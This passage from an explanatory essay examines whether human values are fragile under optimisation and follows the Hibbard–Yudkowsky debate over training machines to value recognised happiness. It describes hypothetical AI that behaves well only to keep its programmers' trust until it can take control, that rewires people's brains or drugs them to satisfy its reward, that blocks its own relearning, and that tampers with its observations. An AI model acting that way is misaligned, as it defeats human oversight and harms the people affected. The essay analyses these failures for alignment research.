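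Another remedy is to forbid the robot to change anything the proxy omits, so every gain in the proxy is a real gain. But this can prevent the robot from helping. With *c* fixed at 26, only four units remain for *a* and *b*, and the starting division of two each is already the best. The paper avoids this problem by combining the two remedies. At each step, the proxy covers the most and the least sensitive attributes while everything else stays fixed, and then the person chooses the attributes again. Under the model's assumptions, this eventually reaches the best possible state.

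One NeurIPS reviewer objected that keeping things fixed is often undesirable in a world that changes by itself. If a tree is growing and its height isn't in the proxy, the robot has to keep cutting it back. The reviewer also noted that working out which attributes are most sensitive requires the true utility function, which designers could simply give to the robot if they had it. This second point seems slightly too strong, since a hungry person knows that food matters most right now without being able to describe everything else they value. But people overlook things they have always had, such as clean air, and would be likely to leave them out of the proxy.

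### Slightly wrong by what measure?

Turner thinks the question "is value fragile?" is incomplete. He treats fragility as a measure of how much worse the outcome becomes for people if we alter the motivations of whatever is steering events, given a starting situation and the dynamics, meaning everything that determines how events unfold from there. The answer therefore depends on the dynamics as well as on human values.

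For example, Turner contrasts a system that maximises a flawed utility function with a quantiliser, which optimises less hard. A quantiliser might pick at random from the best-rated 1% of the things a person would ordinarily do. If ordinary behaviour leads to a particular disaster one time in a million, choosing from the top 1% can make that disaster at most a hundred times as likely, which is a chance of one in 10,000. A maximiser has no such limit, and if its flawed function rates the disaster highest, it will choose the disaster every time.

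Turner also mentions a limit on how much even a perfect maximiser can lose. Suppose a flawed function *u′* never differs from the true function *u* by more than ε, for any outcome at all. Let *w*\* be the outcome that is truly best and *w′* the one that *u′* rates highest. Then

*u*(*w′*) ≥ *u′*(*w′*) − ε ≥ *u′*(*w*\*) − ε ≥ *u*(*w*\*) − 2ε

The middle step holds because *w′* scores at least as high under *u′* as any other outcome. The loss is therefore at most 2ε, so values aren't fragile if "slightly wrong" means that the error is small for every outcome.

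A description can be exactly right about everything people have seen and badly wrong elsewhere. In the multiplicative example, the proxy 10 × *a* × *b* equals the true value whenever *c* is 10, so someone who had only ever lived with ten units of *c* would find no mistake in it. But when *a* and *b* are 15 and *c* is 0, the proxy gives a score of 2,250 to a world that is worth nothing, and the maximiser chooses that world because of the error.

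John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, had made a related point before Turner. Calling a description "close" to human values requires a measure of distance, and nobody knows which measure is relevant. Two outcomes that seem nearly identical to a person may be far apart in a machine's internal representation, and the reverse can also happen. Wentworth thought values might be fairly robust under a human sense of similarity but were fragile under many mathematically simple measures.

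He agreed with much of Turner's account but wanted to keep the dynamics out of the definition. Researchers could then ask which distance measures make values fragile, and reuse the answer in many scenarios. If one AI quickly became dominant, the relevant measure would probably depend on what that AI treats as similar. In an economy of competing AI-run companies, outcomes with similar profits might count as close, even if they differed greatly for people.

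Wentworth sketched a simple model of this. Let *w*\* be a world in which true utility is at its peak. Near a smooth peak, utility is roughly

*u*(*w*) ≈ *u*(*w*\*) − ½ (λ₁d₁² + λ₂d₂² + …)

where d₁, d₂ and so on are the distances moved in different directions, and each λ measures how sharply value falls in that direction. If one λ is 0.02, moving one unit that way costs 0.01. If another is 200, the same distance costs 100. Values are robust when circumstances allow a system to move only in directions with a small λ, and fragile when it can move far in a direction with a large one.

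Wentworth said the model has a very long list of problems. One is that it applies only near the peak. There, halving an error cuts the loss to a quarter, so sufficiently small moves in any direction lose little value. A powerful optimiser may move far beyond the region where the approximation holds.

By the end of their exchange, Turner and Wentworth had more or less agreed on the question: among the worlds a system can actually reach, does the one that the flawed function rates highest also rate close to the top under the true function? The dynamics affect the answer by determining which worlds are reachable. Turner liked this formulation but wasn't sure there were good theorems to find.

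### Speed and correction

Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, doubts that fragility makes disaster likely. She notes that the usual examples involve written descriptions that leave something out entirely. Machines have learned what faces look like from data, without anyone writing a definition, and a description of values learned that way may contain different kinds of mistakes. She also thinks the argument assumes a fast takeover, after which the AI keeps its original values forever. If AI systems instead become a large part of the world while people can still modify and replace them, the outcome depends on whether people correct the errors faster than the systems gain influence.

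In the thirty-unit example, the same flaw in the proxy can do little or great damage, depending on how fast the robot works and how often people review it. Suppose value is multiplicative, the world starts at 10, 10 and 10, and people review the robot's work every six months. If the robot takes half a unit of *c* each month and splits it between *a* and *b*, people find 11.5, 11.5 and 7 at the first review, and 93% of the value remains. If it takes five units a month, *c* is gone after two months, and so is all the value. Whether people can repair the damage depends on what *c* is, since they can replant a garden but can't bring back an extinct species or easily regain control of a government.

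Grace accepts that the systems might still gain power quickly enough to make somewhat wrong values permanent. But she suggests that by then their values might be close enough to human ones that people would recognise the result as a wonderful utopia, even if not the best one imaginable. This is plausible if the remaining errors resemble a wrong weight or a missing additive good, but much less plausible if they concern something like consciousness.

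Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, suggested that a machine might not need a complete description of human values if it understood and respected people's desire to stay in control. It would ask permission before doing anything drastic and irreversible, so people could catch mistakes even if it became powerful quickly. The machine would still need to recognise which actions call for permission and to explain them honestly. If it asked to produce more *a* and *b* without mentioning *c*, an owner's approval would mean very little. But asking too often does less harm than asking too rarely, because it mostly wastes time. A machine that asks whenever it is unsure therefore needs only a fairly crude idea of what people care about.

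Yudkowsky also concludes that because values are fragile, people need a way to recover from errors, so a highly intelligent machine would have to be corrigible, or willing to be corrected. A machine that wasn't corrigible would be a serious problem for Grace's more hopeful scenario. If it expected people to change its goal, it might behave well until they no longer could. Training would then reward its good behaviour but no longer push its goal closer to what people wanted, so the goal could remain far from that.

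Milder optimisation would give people more time to notice mistakes, and it wouldn't require the machine to want correction. A robot that had to stop after moving eight units from the starting division of 2, 2 and 26 would reach 6, 6 and 18. This division is worth 648, more than six times the original value, and leaves plenty of *c*. But the maximum is 1,000, so the robot's owners would have a reason to let it continue, especially if a competitor's robot had no such limit.

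## Can a simple machine learn to recognise happiness for a stronger one?

Much of the argument about teaching values to weak machines goes back to a short magazine column, *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001). Hibbard expected people to build machines far more intelligent than themselves within about a hundred years, and he wanted those machines to be safe. He rejected fixed laws, such as Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being, because laws are ambiguous and a very intelligent machine might look for loopholes. Animals learn from built-in likes and dislikes, so he proposed giving machines an emotion, love for all humans, to guide everything they learned.

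Hibbard proposed that engineers first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as a reward, positive when people were happy and negative when they were unhappy. The more intelligent machines would also learn to predict future happiness, and the predictions would count towards the reward. Hibbard also suggested adding measures of quality of life, such as health and wealth.

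In the kitchen robot's formula, the simple machine supplies the scores, U(*o*), and the intelligent machine supplies the predictions, P(*o* | *a*). The scores stay the same even if the predictions improve.

Hibbard saw that a machine that maximised average happiness might gain from the deaths of unhappy people, so his model was a mother who values each of her children and attends most to the one in need. He also thought it very dangerous to give machines any values that served their own interests. He did not discuss what would happen if the recogniser made mistakes.

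### From mannequins to smiley faces

Yudkowsky attacked the idea on a mailing list in May 2003. He wrote that a pleasure drug, which he called "euphoride", would satisfy a machine that wanted happy faces and voices, and so would quintillions of tiny mechanical mannequins. The machine would seem to work as long as it could not replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose the fight if it tried.

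Hibbard answered the next day that such a machine would hardly be intelligent. In his view, intelligence is mainly the ability to model the world and predict the long-term effects of one's behaviour. An intelligent mind would learn that people are happy when they have loving families, enough food, freedom and friends, and unhappy when they are lonely, hungry or addicted to drugs. A baby begins by responding to its mother's warmth, milk and smiles, and a much richer love grows out of these simple rewards. Hibbard said that he values the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but his model of the world never leads him to consider replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

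The baby is a good example of how simple rewards can lead to rich values, at least in a human brain, and shard theory later built on a similar idea. But Hibbard cared about his wife in many ways besides liking the sound of her voice, and those other concerns rule out the tape recorder. A machine with only that reward would learn from its world model that loving families and tape recorders both produce happy voices. Looking further ahead would, if anything, make the recorder more attractive, because it doesn't fall ill or get bored.

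In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft of his book chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). The chapter quoted Hibbard's proposal and replaced the mannequins with something simpler, a tiny picture of a smiley face. Yudkowsky asked whether a neural network trained to recognise smiling faces would also accept the picture. If it did, a superintelligence with that network as its goal might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. The two men argued about this by email through June 2006, and Yudkowsky set out his side at length in *Magical Categories* (2008).

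### Telling things apart and sorting them

Hibbard first responded, in an email headed *Re: Two draft papers*, that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human. Hibbard (2006) wrote that tiny pictures of smiley faces would certainly not fool it, since people today can easily tell the difference.

Yudkowsky (2006) replied that this confuses discriminating with classifying. A computer can discriminate between two pictures, or notice that they differ, by comparing them pixel by pixel. Classifying them means deciding which belong under "smile". He agreed that a superintelligence could easily discriminate between a smiley face and a smiling person. But nothing in a picture marks it as a positive or negative example, so a machine can't classify the pictures just by noticing that they differ.

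Labelled examples are supposed to supply the missing information, and very small pictures show how much of it they can supply. There are 2^9 = 512 possible black-and-white pictures of 3 × 3 pixels. A concept is any rule that answers yes or no for every picture, so there are 2^512 concepts, a number with 155 digits. Each label on a new picture eliminates exactly half of the remaining concepts, so 2^(512 − *n*) are left after *n* labels.

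| Pictures labelled | Pictures not yet labelled | Concepts that fit all the labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 512 | 2^512 |
| 100 | 412 | 2^412 |
| 500 | 12 | 4,096 |
| 511 | 1 | 2 |

The last two concepts disagree about the one remaining picture. At every earlier stage, the remaining concepts are also evenly split on each unlabelled picture, because each concept can be paired with another that differs from it only on that picture. A learner that treated all concepts alike would therefore learn nothing about new pictures from any number of labels. In Yudkowsky's example, each picture has 256 × 256 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible pictures and 2^(2^65,536) concepts.

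Real learners succeed because they don't treat all concepts alike. Suppose a learner considers only rules of the form "at least *m* pixels are black", with *m* running from 0 to 10. Four well-chosen labels are always enough to find the right one of these eleven rules. But no number of labels will teach this learner "the top row is black", because that rule isn't among the eleven. The count therefore shows that success depends on whether the learner's inductive bias suits the concept, which the labels can't guarantee. It doesn't show that machines can't learn human concepts.

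Yudkowsky illustrated the danger with two sets of data, one that the machine trains on while it is weak and another that it encounters after becoming a superintelligence. The table groups his examples by kind.

| Kind of example | Number in first set | Label | Number in second set | Label people want | Label from another rule that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 3 | + | 1 | + | + |
| Frown | 4 | − | 2 | − | − |
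| Cat | 2 | − | 2 | − | − |
| Boat or car | 2 | − | 0 | | |
| Galaxy | 0 | | 2 | − | − |
| Nanofactory | 0 | | 2 | − | − |
| Molecular smiley face | 0 | | 2 | − | + |

The last two columns both agree with everything in the first set. So do many others, because all 2^11 = 2,048 ways of labelling the second set are possible if nothing restricts the rule.

People feel it is obvious that a molecular smiley face isn't a smile, and Yudkowsky thinks this feeling hides the difficulty. Someone sorting paintings would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint. Hibbard excludes the molecular smiley face because he knows the word is being used to tell a powerful machine what to bring about, and he doesn't want a galaxy of smiley faces. His values help him decide what counts as a smile, without his noticing. A machine that lacks those values needs another way to decide.

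Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, pointed out that even basic neural networks can learn to tell smiley faces from human faces. To teach a network this, the trainers have to think of smiley faces and label some as negative examples. They would also have to think of dolls, masks and wax heads, along with whatever a far more intelligent machine might invent.

### What training can show

Yudkowsky supported his case with the story of a tank classifier that had learned to detect the weather instead of tanks. He said the story might not be true, and it probably isn't. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many versions, which differ on whether the network picked up on clouds, the time of day or how the film was developed. The story probably began with a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s, about research whose data avoided the problem.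 *Detecting Tanks* quotes a 1992 article that already called the story a legend.

There is better evidence for the same kind of failure. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier that seemed to tell wolves from dogs but actually detected snow, to test whether people would notice. Almost all the participants identified the snow once they saw an explanation of what the classifier was responding to, so people can sometimes catch a shortcut by checking what a classifier responds to. An accidental case rests only on the firsthand recollection of Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. A friend of his in Italy had a perceptron, an early kind of neural network, that could distinguish the written scores of Bach's chorales from those of chorales by conservatory students. Minsky looked through the pages and noticed that one set had whole notes in a bottom corner where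 the other had quarter notes. His friend checked and found that the machine had been using this difference.

Testing does offer some protection, and a standard calculation shows how much. Suppose a learner has *H* candidate rules and picks one that fits *n* labelled examples drawn at random. A rule that is wrong more than a fraction ε of the time fits all *n* examples with probability below (1 − ε)^*n*, which is at most e^(−ε*n*). The chance that any rule this bad fits all the examples is therefore at most *H* × e^(−ε*n*). With a million rules and 10,000 examples, the learner can be 99% confident that its rule is wrong less than 0.2% of the time.

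This guarantee doesn't hold under distribution shift, and a powerful machine causes such a shift by changing the world and choosing which things to create. If a recogniser wrongly accepts one kind of object in a billion, random testing will almost certainly miss it. A machine that searches for the easiest way to satisfy the recogniser may create that kind of object.

Yudkowsky (2006) argued that trainers never get the chance to teach an AI that smiley faces don't count as happiness, because a young AI can't yet fill the galaxy with them. By the time it can, the reward from so many smiley faces would far outweigh the penalty for its trainers' frowns.

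A reader of *Magical Categories* added that the machine might behave well for another reason. Suppose it adds up smiles, can get 10,000 of them by pleasing its programmers, and expects 10^20 if it gains control of enough matter. Raising its chance of gaining control by one in a billion is then worth 10^11 smiles, ten million times as many as it can get from the programmers. If it understands its situation, its main reason to please them is to keep their trust, so its good behaviour is very weak evidence of what it would do later. Yudkowsky's 2003 message had already hinted at this by describing a machine that calculates whether it could win.

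### Three replies from Hibbard

Hibbard's best-known reply is that the smiley-face story contradicts itself, because the machine in it is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but can't tell a smiley face from a human face. He thought this showed that Yudkowsky preferred drama to reason.

In the 2001 design, though, the intelligence and the supposed stupidity belong to different parts. The strong machine makes the plans, but a simple machine has already fixed what counts as happiness. The strong machine can distinguish smiley faces from people and still make smiley faces, because its reward depends on what the recogniser classifies as happiness. Hibbard could avoid this by making the recogniser as discerning as a person, as he promised in 2006. But then it would no longer be the product of a "relatively simple" machine, and the engineers would have to solve the hard part of the problem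 before building the superintelligence.

Yudkowsky also overstated his case when he claimed that a network the size of a galaxy would have made the same mistake about the tanks. A larger network can have a different inductive bias, so it might learn a different rule from the same photographs, though not necessarily a better one.

Hibbard also accused Yudkowsky of confusing reinforcement learning, or learning from reward, with one algorithm for it. Hibbard (2006) described reinforcement learning as a problem that many algorithms could solve. He counted evolution as an example, because survival reinforces mutations, and science as another, because successful predictions reinforce theories. He believed that human brains also work this way, using algorithms that nobody yet understands. He therefore argued that the failure of a primitive neural network is no evidence about the algorithm a superintelligence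 would use. In his view, Yudkowsky would have to show that reinforcement learning in general leads to a failure of either intelligence or friendliness.

Hibbard is right that one bad network doesn't discredit the whole framework. But the count of concepts applies to anything that generalises from labels, not just neural networks. Yudkowsky complained that a designer can always appeal to some better algorithm without saying what it is. He wrote that, by that reasoning, he could claim that safe AI needs only a computer program and treat the choice of program as an implementation detail.

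Still, the count doesn't show that every algorithm would fail. In 2003 Yudkowsky called Hibbard's architecture "invariably fatal", but nothing in his argument supports "invariably". The argument does support the more modest claim that nobody should rely on a learner for this job without some reason to think its bias matches people's.

Hibbard replied that a sufficiently intelligent machine will learn to classify things as people do if its reward for learning classifications is agreement with people. People constantly apply words to things they have never seen before, and they mostly agree, which is how they manage to understand one another. Practically everyone would say that a molecular smiley face isn't a human being, even though nobody has seen one. So people know where the boundary lies, and a machine could learn it by learning to predict their judgments. Hibbard accepted that people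 disagree about some cases and that no machine could match everyone on those.

By this point the two men agreed about what a recogniser would have to do. Yudkowsky had suggested replacing "recognise as accurately as any human" with "classify in the same way humans do", and Hibbard thought this wording was better. Hibbard's reply also answers, in principle, the objection that many concepts fit the same labels, because a learner that models people well has a reason to prefer some of those concepts to others.

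It helps the 2001 proposal much less. To predict what people would say about something unlike any training example, a machine has to have learned a good deal about what people know and want. Hibbard assumed a "sufficiently intelligent mind", but his original plan gave the task to a simple machine and then made the result permanent. Any verdicts that the simple machine had failed to learn would stay wrong even after a better judge became available.

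People's agreement can also break down in the cases where it matters. Yudkowsky's example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage who could still breathe, and whose care became a national controversy. A machine that had seen only pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not learn from them whether ending her life support would be murder. The people who labelled the pictures would never have had to consider the issues that divided Americans over her case, so their labels could not reflect them. A powerful machine would create many situations as new as this one. Also, people who agree almost unanimously on what counts as "human" may not agree as closely on what counts as "happy", let alone on moral questions.

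### When the smile is real

Yudkowsky's other objection applies even if the machine learns exactly the right concept. Suppose the recogniser accepts every facial expression that Hibbard would call a smile and rejects everything else. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people. Yudkowsky writes that once it is strong enough, it will rip off your face, wire it into a permanent smile and start making copies.

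A more accurate recogniser would rule out the molecular smiley faces but not the wired faces, because those are smiles. The examples from 2003 already mixed these two problems. The mannequins depend on a recogniser that mistakes dolls for people, while the pleasure drug produces real smiles in real people. One reader of *Magical Categories* agreed with Yudkowsky's general point but called the smiley faces one of the stupidest examples Yudkowsky could have chosen. He suggested a machine that drugs the water supply to make everyone profoundly content. That example is much harder to dismiss, because even a very good recogniser of happiness would classify those people as happy.

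Hibbard could fairly answer that he wanted machines to value happiness, not smiles for their own sake, and that faces and voices were the evidence from which they would learn about it. But then the trainers need the recogniser to distinguish happiness from other concepts that nearly always go with it in ordinary life.

| What the recogniser has learned to detect | What could satisfy it |
|---|---|
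| The shape of a smile | Molecular smiley faces |
| A smile on a living human face | Faces wired into permanent smiles |
| A feeling of happiness | People on a drug in the water supply |

Recordings of ordinary happy people fit all three rows. Trainers could include actors who smile while they are miserable, to help separate the third concept from the others. They would have more trouble finding examples that, like the drug, separate feeling happy from having the kind of life people want. Hibbard's extra measures might help a little, because someone with a wired face isn't healthy. But health and wealth are also proxies, and a drugged population could be both healthy and wealthy.

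Once the machine has correctly learned "happiness", the remaining problem is that people don't want happiness alone, so better recognition can't solve it.

### Would an intelligent machine know better?

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, commented on *Magical Categories* when it appeared. He agreed that making an AI maximise happy faces was a bad idea, because the goal was too shallow to reflect what its designers intended. But he thought Hibbard had a point about intelligence. Legg considered the ability to form reliable, deep abstractions perhaps the most important part of intelligence, so he thought a superintelligent machine would not confuse smiling faces with happy people. It might still turn the world into happy faces if that was its goal, but not by accident.

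Yudkowsky replied that he was talking about classification, and that no single abstraction is the right one for a given example. An apple can be classed as a red thing, a product of evolution or an economic resource. A superintelligence would recognise that the smile of someone whose face has been badly burned is an unusual case, but this wouldn't settle whether to count it as a smile. He also used Legg's point against Hibbard, arguing that if the reward is for smiling faces, a machine that never confuses them with happiness will keep pursuing the faces.

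Both men thought that a machine could know the difference and still make the wrong thing, so their positions are closer than they look. But Legg's point weakens the argument from counting, because a learner with good abstractions has far fewer than 2^512 serious candidates to choose from. An apple has perhaps a few dozen interesting descriptions, and a handful of well-chosen examples might identify the intended one. The strong machine would have this advantage, whereas Hibbard's plan leaves the choice of description to the weak one.

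Rob Bensinger emphasised this difference in timing in his 2013 essay "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care". He was answering the argument that a machine too stupid to understand "be friendly" is too stupid to be dangerous, and that a machine able to understand it will do as we ask. The second step doesn't follow, because a superintelligence may understand its makers' wishes better than they do and still have no goal that refers to those wishes. The makers can't use its understanding to write the goal, because they have to write the first version, which Bensinger calls the seed, before the superintelligence exists. If the seed doesn't already care about what its programmers meant, nothing it discovers later will change that.

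In the comments on *Magical Categories*, Bensinger conceded that a superintelligence too dumb to understand human values may make no sense, but he thought it perfectly possible for an AI to be smart enough to program better AIs and still too dumb to understand those values. A commenter replied that the problem arises only because designers wall off the machine's goal from everything else it learns. If its moral sense developed along with its other abilities, the commenter argued, it should get better at ethics as it gets better at mathematics. Bensinger answered that we can reward a machine for improving at arithmetic because we already know how to check the answers, but we have no test that rewards all and only good actions. The commenter pointed out that people also grow up without a perfect moral test, and most turn out well enough. That is a reasonable point about people, who start with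 similar brains and needs, but a programmer would still need to know how to get a machine to develop in the same direction.

Bensinger's argument also assumes that a system would become dangerous before it understood people well. If the understanding came first, the system's designers could try to use it to define the system's goal. They would still have to make the system pursue that goal.

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, took Hibbard's side in his 2014 essay *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*. He calls the machine in Yudkowsky's story the "Smiley Tiling Berserker" and argues that it is incoherent. An intelligent machine would know that its reasoning can go wrong, that its concepts are imprecise and that its programmers make mistakes. When everyone protested that its plan resulted from a design error, it would have overwhelming evidence that they were right. To carry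 on regardless, it would have to treat its own conclusions as infallible, which Loosemore calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He argues that a machine that ignored evidence in this way would have done so from early in its development, so it could never have become superintelligent.

A reply headed *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* questions this account of what Yudkowsky believes. On the commenter's reading, the AI listens to the protests and learns that the programmers regard its goal as a mistake, but it was never programmed to want what they meant. Another commenter imagined a machine that maximises a quantity called B001, which its programmers intended as a definition of benevolence. The machine may learn that they would have preferred B002, but it has no more reason to switch than Soares's machine had to accept retraining. Loosemore objected that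 this just repeated the view he had refuted.

The commenters have the stronger argument, because doubt about one's beliefs is different from doubt about one's goals. This difference also explains how such a machine could develop without trouble. Factual errors make it worse at achieving its goal, so it has a reason to correct them, but a mismatch between that goal and its makers' wishes doesn't hinder it once they can no longer interfere.

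Loosemore makes a stronger case with his practical suggestion that programmers add what he calls checking code, which would make the machine consult them whenever its plans might conflict with their intentions. Yudkowsky had called this an extremely good idea, but warned that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine with checking code wouldn't consult them before doing that.

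The answer depends on how the check works. If the programmers' satisfaction is one more quantity to maximise, the machine can score highly by rewiring them. If the machine needs approval for any action from programmers it has left alone, the rewiring plan fails because they would refuse it. Loosemore thinks it would be trivial to rank such a rule above efficiency. That may well be easy, but somebody still has to define what counts as an action, or as leaving a person alone, without relying on a concept that the machine has learned wrongly.

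A check of this kind also keeps people involved after the machine has become powerful, unlike a reward that simple machines fixed in advance. Hibbard had dropped the fixed reward from his plan by 2004. He told Yudkowsky in 2006 that he now wanted machines to keep learning to recognise people and their emotions, and that he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from the 2001 version.

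## Did Hibbard's later designs answer the objection?

In 2006 Hibbard still thought that a superintelligent machine's basic reward should be everyone's long-term happiness, but he no longer wanted to use a fixed recogniser to detect it. He expected technology to alter people's bodies and minds, and a machine with a fixed idea of a human being might stop recognising them.

### A recogniser that keeps learning

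Hibbard proposed the replacement in *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research*, a 2004 symposium paper. It divides the machine into two sets of learning processes. One set learns to recognise people and their happiness, and is rewarded by agreement from the people it currently recognises. The other set learns how to act in the world, and is rewarded by human happiness as the first set measures it. Hibbard wanted no other reward to shape the machine's outward behaviour.

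Yudkowsky saw no important difference between Hibbard's later proposal and the 2001 plan. He changed his counterexample from molecular smiley faces to molecular speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!", and said that Hibbard was again relying on the machine to be intelligent enough to recognize that the chirps aren't real agreement.

Taken literally, this reply addresses the wrong part of the machine. The recognising processes are rewarded for agreement, but they can't build speakers because they don't act. The acting processes could build speakers, and although they aren't directly rewarded for agreement, they have an indirect reason to seek it. A looser standard of who is human and happy would bring them more reward, and everything the machine counts as a person helps to set that standard. If agreement means a majority and eight billion people are alive, the machine needs just over eight billion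 speakers that pass as people, and once a few have passed, they can vote to admit more.

Whether the acting processes would do this depends on which standard they use to rate a future, which the 2004 paper does not specify. If they use the standard they have today, they will give a galaxy of speakers no value unless that standard already accepts speakers. If they use the standard they will have then, they can gain by changing it. But as Soares pointed out, a machine that always judges by today's standard has a reason to block relearning. Continued learning is most useful when a machine gains power slowly and people still cast nearly all the votes, because they can then correct mistakes that the 2001 design would have made permanent.

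In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) responded to critics who said his machines would build huge numbers of smiling dolls. He called it absurd to think that people could recognise human happiness more accurately than a superintelligent machine. This answer is stronger for the later design than for the 2001 one, because the recogniser is now part of the intelligent machine and can improve with it. But a machine that recognises people accurately could still gain by changing them.

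### Six conditions and the pleasure centres

In June 2006 Hibbard complained that Yudkowsky was attacking a trivial example. If Yudkowsky believed that learning from reward could produce intelligence but never friendliness, Hibbard wanted him to show it for a machine that meets six conditions:

1. It recognises people and their emotions as accurately as any human, and keeps relearning this as people change.
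2. It counts people who have died as maximally unhappy, so it has no reason to kill unhappy people.
3. It combines people's happiness in a way that doesn't reward a mere increase or decrease in their number, for example by averaging.
4. It gives unhappiness more weight than happiness, so it concentrates on helping unhappy people.
5. It models every person and what makes that person happy in the long term.
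6. It models how people interact and how this affects each person's happiness.

To see what the second condition does, suppose that on a scale from 0 to 1, eight people have a happiness of 0.8 and two have 0.1, for an average of 0.66. If the two unhappy people die, the average rises to 0.8 when they are no longer counted, but falls to 0.64 when they are counted as zero.

Yudkowsky dismissed the six conditions as rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. This was a bit unfair, since the second and third close real loopholes. But none of the six defines happiness, which was the problem that Robin Lee Powell, another member of the mailing list, raised.

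Powell wrote that the machine would find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard referred him to the 2005 paper, which says that machines should value expressions of long-term life satisfaction over immediate pleasure. Powell answered that the machine could switch on the "satisfaction centers" instead. Hibbard replied that most people wouldn't call this life satisfaction. He said they recognise it in people who are active, have love in their lives, do meaningful work and enjoy intelligent conversation, and he expected the machine to do the same.

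Powell then said he cares about what people say they want, while Hibbard's machine cares only about what makes them happy. Hibbard thought what people say is a very important part of how they express their emotions. He also expected the machine's extreme sympathy for people to produce a moral system, although he was open to it needing other motives.

Hibbard's appeal to life satisfaction is an improvement. The machine must produce lives that other people would judge to be good, which rules out both the wired faces and the drug in the water supply. But "happiness" now includes love, work, curiosity and much else on Frankena's list, so it may be nearly as complex as human values as a whole. The first condition also causes trouble if the machine stimulates everyone's satisfaction centres, because those people will still be human and will all report that their lives are going very well, and nobody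 else will be left to ask.

### Scoring the world instead of the observations

Hibbard's later, more mathematical work first addressed a simpler kind of cheating, in which an agent tampers with its own senses. The AI researchers Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. They argued that an agent that gets its reward through its observations would use the box. The kitchen robot would do something similar if it taped a photograph of a clean kitchen over its camera.

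Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed that an agent should calculate utility from its model of the world. Let *h* be the history of everything the agent has done and observed. The agent first chooses the program *q* that best explains this history:

λ(*h*) = the *q* that maximises P(*h* | *q*) × ρ(*q*)

Here P(*h* | *q*) is the probability that *q* would produce those observations in response to those actions, and ρ(*q*) is a prior probability that favours short programs. The chosen program is the agent's world model, and the utility of the history is

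*u*(*h*) = sum over *z* of P(*z* | *h*, λ(*h*)) × U(*h*, *z*)

where *z* is a possible history of the model's internal states. For the kitchen robot, these might include whether the worktops were really clean at each moment. The history contains the robot's own actions, so a good model takes the tape into account. The photograph is then no evidence that the worktops are clean, and putting it up doesn't increase the robot's utility.

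In one of Hibbard's two toy examples, the world contains a true-or-false value that may change once every four steps, and the agent scores 1 whenever its previous action matches the current value. An agent that keeps watching knows the value on three steps out of four and guesses on the other, so it averages (3 × 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875. An agent that feeds itself false observations can only guess, so it averages 0.5.

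For the other example, Hibbard proves that an agent with the right model won't use the delusion box, and he argues less formally that it is very likely to learn that model. He acknowledges that two examples don't prove the result for any broad class of agents. Both examples also depend on the world having some randomness. In a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model doesn't need to keep observing, so its utility function gives it no reason to keep its observations accurate.

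The designer also has to describe the goal before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard's sample utility function is 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. Hibbard assumes that an algorithm can then find John Smith and his health in the learned model, as it must for the function to work. Soares's diamond example raises the same difficulty. If nothing in the model matches the description, the agent may fail or keep looking. It would be worse if the description matched the wrong thing, such as John Smith's medical records, because the agent could improve those without making him healthier.

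The paper also proves that an agent won't choose to rewrite its utility function. The proof assumes that the agent discounts future utility at a constant rate, that the environment can't read or alter its program, and that it changes itself only when the change is a strict improvement. The result also holds for bad utility functions, so a machine that valued the medical records would keep that mistake.

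### A powerful learner that doesn't act

Muehlhauser and Helm had concluded from psychological research that people can't write down their own values accurately. In his 2012 paper *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, Hibbard suggested that a machine might learn them statistically. Translation software had already done better by learning from samples of real language than by following experts' rules. But he thought that learning human values requires powerful AI, which is safe only if it already knows them. He had therefore abandoned the idea that fairly simple machines could teach those values.

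Hibbard's solution was to separate learning from acting. A first-stage agent observes people and their surroundings for a period that its designers choose, works out the best model λ(*h*), reports it and does nothing else. A second-stage agent then uses the model to act.

The first agent needs to observe actions to learn what they lead to. Hibbard therefore has it watch many separate "surrogate" agents, which have roughly human abilities, as they talk to people. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) gives a fuller version of the design, in which each surrogate talks to just one person and never to other surrogates, so that none develops a model of human society.

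Hibbard proves two results about the first agent. One is that a computer can find the best model of any finite history in a finite number of steps. A program's score is the probability it gives the history multiplied by its prior probability, which is 4 to the power of minus its length in bits. A program that stores the whole history in a table reproduces it with certainty, so if that program is *n* bits long, it scores 4^(−*n*). Every longer program scores less, so the search can stop at *n* bits. But even if *n* is only 1,000, there are 2^1001 − 1 programs to consider, a number with 302 digits. In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, Hibbard (2019) accepts that the design is not practically computable.

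The other result is that the first agent will report its model honestly and take no other action. It chooses the model *q* that maximises P(*h* | *q*) × ρ(*q*), and the history *h* has ended by the time it reports anything, so a misleading report can't improve its score. It also makes no predictions about how people will use the report. This removes the danger that a machine that learns while acting will manipulate people to make them easier to predict.

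But the proof covers only the first agent. The surrogates do influence people, and Hibbard assumes they are safe. Building machines that can talk to everyone without manipulating them might be a large part of the original problem. An honest report can also be wrong about people, because the proof guarantees only that the agent reports the highest-scoring model.

### Asking people before changing them

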